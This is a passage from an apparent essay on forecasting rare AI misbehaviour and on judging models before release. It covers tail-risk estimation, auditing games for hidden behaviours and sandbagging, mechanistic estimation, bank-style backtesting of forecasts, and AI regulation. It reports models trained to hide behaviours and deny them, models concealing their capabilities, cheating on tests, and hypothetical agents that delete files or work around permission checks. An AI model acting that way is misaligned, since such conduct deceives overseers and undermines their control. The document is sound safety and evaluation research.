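The average error across those settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72% figure, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. Most of the true probabilities were tiny, so the errors looked small in absolute terms.

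Underestimates are the dangerous error here, and the method underestimated the risk only 34% of the time. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores, instead of just the ten highest, underestimated it 72% of the time. Its errors were also larger, averaging a factor of about 250.

Jones and colleagues also forecast when a model would choose power-seeking, self-preserving or similar actions in multiple-choice questions. They varied the standing instructions that told the model what kind of assistant to be. Even when no instructions in the test sample made the model more likely than not to choose the bad action, the method estimated how often instructions that did would appear in a larger set. Its estimates were typically off by a factor of about 11, compared with more than 10,000 for the simpler alternative. A model's choice on a multiple-choice question may differ from what it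 would do with real tools.

As with any extrapolation, the trend this method relies on may not continue. The researchers assumed that later requests would come from the same source as the test requests, but real attackers change their approach when one fails. They also extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude, because checking a forecast for billions of requests would have cost too much. They expect the trend to hold further out, but nobody has shown this.

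*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to estimate the probability of a harmful answer to each request with fewer samples. The researchers adjust the model's internal activity to make an unsafe version that gives harmful answers much more often. They sample from that version, then weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers from the unsafe version are harmful, and each is 100,000 times less likely under the original. The estimate for the original is 100 ÷ 1,000 ÷ 100,000, or one in a million. Finding one such answer by ordinary sampling would take about a million attempts.

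If the original model fails in a way that the unsafe version seldom does, the estimate will usually be too low. The method also gives no information about requests that nobody has thought to test.

These techniques help with failures that are rare because they depend on an unlucky reply or an unusual request, but they don't help much with a model that waits for a signal nobody can fake before it misbehaves. Its probability of misbehaving would be close to zero on every test request and jump when the signal arrived, so the test results would contain no trend to extrapolate. This supports Hubinger's objection about transfer, but only for models that conceal what they would do. For ordinary rare failures, predictive success on testable cases carried over, at least roughly, to cases 100 times rarer.

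### Looking for concealed behaviour

Researchers who understand models well enough should be able to find problems that tests miss, and there is some evidence that they can. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025), from OpenAI, examines why training a model on a narrow kind of bad advice can make it malicious in general. For example, after training on incorrect advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly.

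The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into millions of simpler components called features. They found a feature that had become more active after the bad training and that responds to text associated with toxic characters. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and weakening it in the badly trained models improved their answers. The feature was active in every misaligned model they examined, and its activity sometimes indicated misalignment before their behavioural test detected any.

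Wang and colleagues identified a cause, changed it and got the effect they expected, which is the kind of result advocates of understanding want. But they found the feature by comparing models they already knew to be good or bad. Their behavioural test used only 44 prompts, so a larger one might have caught the problem just as early. *From Data to Behavior* describes a method that amplifies faint internal signals to give a warning before training starts. If researchers amplify them too much, the model may produce nonsense before any unwanted behaviour appears.

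Auditing games are a harder test. One team trains a model to have a hidden behaviour, and a second team tries to find it without being told what it is. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secretly favouring Russia's interests or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers, and trained them not to confess. An AI investigator took the second team's place. It questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour.

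With ordinary conversation alone, the investigator included the right answer among its guesses 35.5% of the time. It did best with tools that needed no access to the model's internals. One of these used a helper model to write many varied openings for the model under investigation to continue as plain text, which raised the success rate to 58.0%. Tools that read or altered internal activity helped with some of the easier models but did worse than ordinary conversation on those with the strongest training against confession. On the hardest group of models, no tool improved the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points.

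Internal tools sometimes revealed what conversation missed. In one set of 16 attempts, the investigator discovered a model's bias against AI regulation only once. With a sparse autoencoder, it succeeded 8 times, because it saw features related to regulation and asked about them. However, two of the tools that needed no internal access each led to 15 successes out of 16. With another model, the autoencoder showed features about programming contests, but the investigator failed to work out that the model was cheating on programming tests.

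These results partly reflect the investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model that often used its tools badly. Sheshadri and colleagues cite an earlier game in which human teams did better, with three of four discovering that a model had a hidden objective related to reward hacking. But they also think that deliberately implanted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that arise more diffusely in training.

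*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game at the UK AI Security Institute in which human auditors tried to identify models that were sandbagging, or concealing their true capabilities. Two of the five models were sandbagging. After 160 hours of work, the auditors classified only one of the five correctly. Measurements of internal activity correctly pointed to one sandbagger but also produced false alarms, and the auditors found the results hard to trust. With 80 more hours and permission to train the models, they classified two of the five correctly.

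One result from the game supports Hubinger's ranking of evaluations. Training on a single correct example of a task restored both sandbaggers' full performance on it. Some honest models also improved, so the auditors couldn't use improvement as proof of sandbagging, but a developer who only wants to know a model's true ability doesn't need that proof. No comparable training would reveal how a model would behave if it thought nobody was watching.

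### Whether understanding can be measured without prediction

Advocates of prediction have a strong reply, which is that there is no agreed way to measure understanding except by what it lets people predict. Hubinger himself called the lack of a reliable measure a critical open problem. Williams and colleagues write that a natural benchmark for understanding is "whether we can predict models' behavior before deployment". Auditing games also score a kind of prediction, because auditors state what a model will do and someone who knows the answer grades them.

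The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a theoretical research group, has tried to make the connection exact. ARC's *AlgZoo* defines an explanation of why a model performs well as an estimate of the model's accuracy, deduced from the model's structure. Researchers score the explanation by how close it comes to the true accuracy for a given amount of computing, and they aim to do better than ordinary sampling.

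The researchers used a few calculations to deduce an error rate of about 1 in 13,000 for a 10-parameter model that compares two numbers. Measuring that rate by sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs.

ARC's second measure penalises explanations that are just long lists of memorised results, though it still includes a prediction. It counts, in bits, how much a researcher had to look up in the model to build the explanation, then adds how surprising the model's accuracy remains given that explanation. The explanation of the 10-parameter model takes about 40 bits. ARC regards a model as fully understood if the total is no more than the amount of selection that training applied to it.

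An estimate of this kind could in principle cover failures too rare to appear in any sample. In an example from ARC's *Competing with sampling*, a catastrophe happens only if three conditions hold at once, and each holds one time in a million. If researchers can show from the model's structure that the conditions are independent, they can multiply the probabilities and get 1 in 10¹⁸. They would need about 3 million samples to measure the three conditions, but about 10¹⁸ to observe the catastrophe directly.

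Hubinger's objections therefore apply strongly to forecasts based on similar cases, such as a similar model or last month's conversations. They apply much less to forecasts deduced from the mechanism that produces the behaviour, because those forecasts don't rely on the next case resembling the last.

So far, researchers can make such deductions only for networks far simpler than a frontier model. The largest trained model that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters, and serious work on one with 432 has not succeeded. For untrained wide networks, ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports estimates that are more accurate than sampling, without running the network. *Low probability estimation*, a talk on related work, describes methods that use a model's internals to estimate how likely rare outputs are, and that do so better than plain sampling.

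Even complete success might not give Hubinger what he asked for. ARC expects that a full explanation of a large model could be as long as the model and just as incomprehensible to people, so an algorithm would have to process it. A regulator might then have a reliable estimate of the chance of a catastrophe, even though nobody at the company could explain why the model behaves as it does.

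## Whether one evaluation programme can both decide and learn

Developers can't yet deduce a frontier model's behaviour from its structure, so they must base release decisions on forecasts that are sometimes badly wrong. If they record how wrong their forecasts have been, they can judge how far to trust the next one. The same evaluation results can then help to decide a release and correct the theory behind the forecast. Bank supervisors have used a scheme of this kind since the 1990s. For AI, it suits failures that are common enough to count, but is much less useful for a catastrophe that has never happened.

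### The steps in order

Suppose the invented coding assistant sometimes deletes users' files without permission. The developer tolerates this in at most 50 of every 100,000 tasks. A programme that both decides and learns could run as follows:

1. The team writes down its theory and a numerical forecast with a range. It might say that the assistant deletes files mainly when it runs out of disk space, and that this will happen in 10 of every 100,000 tasks, very probably between 3 and 30.
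2. The team freezes the measurement. It fixes the definition of an unauthorised deletion, the grader, the period of use to be measured and the scoring rule. If it later improves the grader, it keeps a copy of the old one to score the old forecast.
3. Someone sets aside tests that nobody may use in developing the model, and the team forecasts those results too.
4. People outside the launch team run the tests. If the developer releases the model, they also run the frozen grader on real use.
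5. They score the forecast against a naive one, usually that the previous model's rate will persist. If the theory does no better over several models, the release gate should use the naive forecast, along with that forecast's own record of errors.
6. The team looks for the source of any error, whether in the mix of tasks, the test environment or the theory itself.
7. The team revises the theory and states what the new version predicts for the next model.
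8. The developer publishes the forecast, the outcome and the explanation, and keeps them all in one public record, including those from theories it has abandoned.

A team that sees no failures in testing shouldn't forecast a rate of zero, because a single failure would refute that forecast. Williams and colleagues avoid this by adding half a failure to the count and one to the number of trials. With no failures in 100,000 trials, this gives a forecast of about 0.5 failures per 100,000.

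The measurement also has to match the forecast. Most banks once tested their risk models against profit figures that included fees, commissions and trades made during the day (Frésard, Pérignon and Wilhelmsson, 2010). The models forecast only changes in the value of positions the bank already held. Steady fee income can hide a trading loss, so a faulty model could pass. An AI developer could make a similar mistake by forecasting deletions per task and then counting them per conversation.

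### How the record can decide a release

Suppose the forecast of 10 per 100,000 comes from a simulation of 100,000 tasks in which the assistant made 10 unauthorised deletions. Using the usual statistics for rare events, the developer can be 95% confident that the rate in tasks like these is below about 17 per 100,000. That is well under the limit of 50, so the model seems to pass easily.

But this calculation allows only for chance in which tasks the simulation included. Real use may differ from the simulation, and the developer can learn how much that matters only by comparing earlier forecasts with what happened. It could divide each past outcome by its forecast and use the largest ratio as a margin of error. If real rates have been up to 10 times the forecast, the upper estimate is 10 × 10 = 100 per 100,000, and the developer holds the model back. If a better theory has cut the worst error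 to a factor of 3, the upper estimate is 30 and the model passes.

The assistant may be the same in both cases, but the developer can release it in the second because it has better evidence that its forecasts are accurate. Under this rule, a developer has a commercial reason to study its errors, since it can then release models it would otherwise have to hold back. The National Bureau of Standards reasoned similarly when it certified Deming's resistor to a far wider margin than its repeated measurements needed.

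A short record of forecasts gives weak protection. If the new forecast is as likely as any earlier one to have the worst underestimate, the chance that its underestimate is worse than all *n* earlier ones is 1/(*n* + 1). That is 1 in 5 after four forecasts and 1 in 20 after nineteen. A developer releases too few models to collect nineteen forecasts of one behaviour quickly, but it can forecast many behaviours for each model. Those forecasts give less protection than the same number from separate models, because one fault in the simulation can spoil several at once.

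A decision can also depend on a single past miss. In OpenAI's 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4, the worst underestimate was by a factor of 21 and the next worst, for extremist content, was by about 3.5. With a margin of 21, a forecast of 10 becomes 210, well over the limit, but with a margin of 3.5 it becomes 35 and the model passes. A developer that thinks it has found and fixed the cause of its worst miss will want to drop that miss from the calculation, but it should keep the wider margin until the corrected method has its own track record.

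A developer that holds a model back never learns how it would have behaved in ordinary use. The developer could instead let a small group use the assistant with their files backed up. Over 20,000 tasks, a rate of 100 deletions per 100,000 tasks would produce about 20 deletions, and a rate of 10 per 100,000 would produce about 2, so the developer would soon have a good idea which rate was closer to the true one.

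### How bank supervisors score forecasts

Large banks can use their own models to help calculate how much capital they must hold against trading losses. Every day, such a bank forecasts its "value at risk", a loss that it expects to exceed on only 1 trading day in 100. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets standards for national supervisors to apply, requires the bank to "backtest" these forecasts by comparing them with its results over the past 250 trading days. A day on which the loss exceeds the forecast is an "exception", and an accurate model should average 2.5 exceptions a year.

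Too many exceptions raise the multiplier that supervisors use to set the bank's capital requirement. The zones and multipliers below come from the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, in the version that took effect in 2023. The probabilities come from the Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996), which introduced the scheme.

| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | Multiplier | Chance for an accurate model | Chance for a model that covers only 97% of days |
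|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0–4 | 1.50 | 89.2% | 12.8% |
| Amber | 5–9 | 1.70–1.92 | 10.8% | 65.1% |
| Red | 10 or more | 2.00 | 0.03% | 22.1% |

Within the amber zone, the multiplier rises with each exception, from 1.70 to 1.76, 1.83, 1.88 and then 1.92. Under the 1996 rules it ranged from 3 to 4, so the maximum penalty was also an increase of one third.

The Committee based the increases roughly on the size of the forecasting error. Five exceptions in 250 days suggest that the bank's forecasts cover 98% of days instead of 99%. If trading results follow a normal distribution, the bank would have to multiply its forecasts by about 1.14 to cover 99%. Multiplying the old base of 3 by 1.14 gives about 3.4, the multiplier for five exceptions. The margin in the file-deletion example also uses past errors to enlarge the next estimate.

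The Committee rejected a single pass mark because any limit on exceptions strict enough to catch most bad models would also fail many good ones. In the amber zone, a bank could avoid the increase only by showing that its model was sound. In the red zone, the increase was automatic and the supervisor could forbid the bank to use the model.

Banks must also document and explain every exception. The 1996 framework sorts the possible explanations into four groups:

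- basic faults, such as a computer dividing by 250 when it should divide by 225
- a model that is too imprecise about some of the bank's holdings
- bad luck, or markets that moved in ways the model did not anticipate
- trading during the day, after the bank had made its forecast.

The Committee suggested breaking the results down by trading unit to trace a problem to its source. Supervisors can therefore check the data, in Deming's terms, by using the number of exceptions to set the capital requirement, while the bank studies the same data and uses the explanations to repair its model.

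A newer test examines whether the model includes the factors that drive a trading desk's profits. The bank takes the daily profit or loss produced by the risk model and compares it with the figure from its main pricing systems for the same positions. It then ranks the days by each figure. If the correlation between the two rankings falls below 0.7, or the two distributions differ too much, the desk must use a standard formula for its capital requirement. A desk can have few exceptions, and so a good forecasting record, and still fail this test.

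AI developers would find all this harder. A bank gets a new outcome every trading day, and even 250 outcomes leave considerable doubt about its risk model, since a model that covers only 98% of days has a 44% chance of staying in the green zone. A bank can also read its losses from its accounts, whereas a developer counting misbehaviour depends on a grader that may miss cases.

A developer doesn't have a good equivalent of capital either. A bank with a poor forecasting record can go on trading because the extra capital absorbs losses. A developer can add safeguards or restrict access, but it can't set aside a reserve that would undo serious harm. The main worry with AI is a single enormous failure, but the zones depend on how many losses exceed the forecast, regardless of their size. A bank could therefore be in the green zone on the day a single loss ruins it.

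### Whether developers would predict honestly

Chan feared that if regulators punished underestimates more heavily, developers would exaggerate the danger to look cautious. Some banks have overstated their risks. In *Do banks overstate their Value-at-Risk?*, Perignon, Deng and Wang (2008) found 2 exceptions in 7,354 trading days at the six largest Canadian commercial banks, when accurate forecasts would have produced about 74. They attribute this partly to extreme caution and partly to banks underestimating how much risks in different lines of business offset one another, so the overstatement may not have been deliberate.

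A developer would gain little at the gate from exaggerating all its forecasts equally. Suppose its honest forecast is 10 and its worst past underestimate was by a factor of 3, so its upper estimate is 30. If it triples every forecast, it now forecasts 30, but no past outcome exceeds its tripled forecast, so its margin falls to 1 and its upper estimate is still 30. The exaggerated forecasts would also score worse than honest ones, and perhaps worse than the naive forecast.

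Developers could get round the rule by overstating their forecasts when little is at stake and understating them when a lot is. Suppose the same developer triples its forecasts for a run of easy models, which brings its margin to 1. It then builds a model for which its honest forecast would be 60, but it writes down 40 and passes. If all its forecasts had been honest, its upper estimate would have been 180.

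*The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) gives evidence, from large American, European and Canadian institutions between 2002 and 2013, that banks understate risk when it suits them. Accurate forecasts should have produced 0.63 exceptions per bank each quarter. The average over the whole period was 0.54, but it was 0.09 in 2002–2006 and 1.52 in 2007–2009.

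Markets were volatile during the financial crisis, which would explain some of the increase even if every bank was honest. But when a bank's equity capital fell by one standard deviation, the bank had 1.17 more exceptions in the following quarter, after allowing for differences between banks and for shocks that affected them all. Banks just inside the amber zone also had almost five times as many exceptions in the next quarter as banks just outside it, which could still lose their green-zone status. Begley and colleagues conclude that banks' risk figures become "least informative precisely when they matter the most".

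A bank that understates its risk saves capital immediately and may face a penalty months later, if anyone notices. Lucas (1998), in *Testing backtesting*, argued for substantially higher penalties. Higher penalties might help with AI too, but a company that believes its future depends on its next launch may not care much about having to meet a wider margin on the following one.

Reducing the developer's discretion seems more promising. When banks were short of capital, the risk they reported followed past market swings less closely, and Begley and colleagues suspected that the banks were using their freedom to choose the model's settings. A developer that commits to a frozen simulation has fewer settings to choose. Better still, someone with no stake in the launch could make the forecast that the gate uses. The developer could also publish its own forecast, so that the accuracy of the two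 could be compared over time.

### Patched theories and slow studies

Defenders of thresholds point out that a team can revise its theory after every miss. The programme doesn't prevent this, but the developer calculates its margin from the forecasts it published, so explaining an old miss differently doesn't change the margin. The team also has to make new forecasts from the revised theory, and if those are wrong too, the developer has to hold back more models.

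Some misses deserve to be set aside. The Basel rules let a bank disregard an exception if it can show that the loss came from a risk it couldn't model, and that it already held more capital against that risk than it lost that day. The bank must notify the supervisor, who can object. The 1996 framework also covered the case where a sudden change in the markets causes ten exceptions for a single reason, but it allowed leniency "only under the most extraordinary circumstances". An AI regulator could similarly set a miss aside only if the developer proves that it has removed the cause, for example by rerunning the failed forecast with the fault corrected.

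A study can also take so long that the model it tests is no longer in use when it ends. Studies of ordinary misbehaviour can avoid this, since OpenAI's measurement period for GPT-5.4 ended three weeks after release, but it is a serious problem for laboratory trials with novices.

A slow trial is still useful if it tests a theory that also applies to later models. Before each trial, evaluators could use the model's scores on quick biology tests to forecast how much it will help novices. The result would show how far to trust the quick tests, which evaluators can run on every new model within days. They would need to widen the margin as models became more capable, because the relationship between quick tests and laboratory work might change. If models advance much faster than evaluators can complete trials, the margin will become so wide that the gate holds back nearly every model, and the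 developer will have to rely on safeguards or judgement.

### Missing data and first catastrophes

Outsiders can't score a developer's forecasts without information about how people use the model. Forecasts from public conversations are a partial substitute, but they are much less accurate for agents. Sheahan and Carroll want companies to compare new public collections, gathered with users' consent, with their private data, so outsiders know which forecasts to trust.

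An auditor could also work inside the company. The auditor could hold the frozen grader, have the company run it on a random sample of conversations, and publish only the counts. A few of its staff would have to read some of the conversations to check that the grader worked and the sample was random. Bank supervisors already depend on private data in this way. This would protect users' privacy reasonably well, though the public would have to trust the auditor.

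Catastrophes are a harder case. A developer can't calculate a margin of error for a kind of event that has never happened, and evidence from the first one would come too late to help its victims. Studying past conversations more closely may not solve this either because, as Williams and colleagues point out, a model's new abilities could create dangers that those conversations don't bring out, however carefully researchers choose them.

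The developer can instead forecast warning signs, such as how often an agent works around a blocked permission. If it forecasts 1 case in 100,000 tasks and finds 20, it has good reason to doubt its estimates of worse behaviour too, and it learns this before a disaster. But an accurate forecast is much weaker evidence that those estimates are right, because nobody can safely test the theory that connects the warning signs to a catastrophe. A model that conceals its intentions might show no warning signs.

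For catastrophic risks, developers should therefore keep capability thresholds and strict safeguards, and tighten them if their forecasting record is poor. A good record of forecasting everyday failures shouldn't justify relaxing a limit on biological weapons.

### Whether anyone has to compare estimates with outcomes

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to requiring such a comparison. When signatories decide whether a risk is acceptable, they must add a safety margin that accounts for uncertainty in their assessments. The Code gives the "historical accuracy of similar assessments" as one example. A signatory that has kept no record could try to comply by allowing for other uncertainties, such as the possibility that testers failed to bring out the model's full ability. The Code's measures on estimating, accepting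 and reviewing risk don't require signatories to publish or score their earlier estimates.

Signatories must make several forecasts that someone could score. They must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached, and may give a range or a probability distribution. They must describe how future versions may differ in capabilities and propensities, and say under what foreseeable conditions their case for accepting the risk would no longer hold. The timeline estimates are part of their framework, and they must record how and why they revise it. The EU's AI Office receives the full text and could compare each estimate with what happened.

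Risk estimates may be purely qualitative, such as "moderate", which makes them much harder to score. Developers can also show that they comply with the AI Act without following the Code. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the European Commission's power to enforce the underlying rules was due to begin on 2 August 2026.

California's SB 53 requires more reporting but no comparison of this kind, at least according to the official digest reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025). Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule, according to the National Law Review. The developers must also report critical safety incidents and, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster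 (2025), review their safety frameworks at least once a year.

The state will therefore receive both estimates and reports of what went wrong, and officials could compare them if they chose. An earlier version of the bill would have required annual independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement. Even those audits would have examined whether a developer had followed its own safety protocol, which it can do perfectly even when its estimates are badly wrong.

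Anthropic's current policy includes a review of past Risk Reports, in which staff must discuss changes in safeguards, missed safety goals, and some decisions to use models internally between reports. For those decisions, they must ask whether the choice still looks reasonable given new information, which is a small part of what Deming meant by "study". But the required topics don't include comparing earlier risk estimates with what happened. Anthropic also commissions an outside review of its compliance about once a year, which, under the policy, will focus on "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes".

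OpenAI could drop its plan to compare forecasts with actual rates without breaking a rule. Anthropic could add a similar comparison to its Risk Reports, but it would first have to state more of its estimates in a form that events could contradict. The absence of a catastrophe doesn't show that the risk of one was "very low". A forecast that agents will work around permission checks in fewer than 10 of every 100,000 internal tasks could prove wrong within a month.
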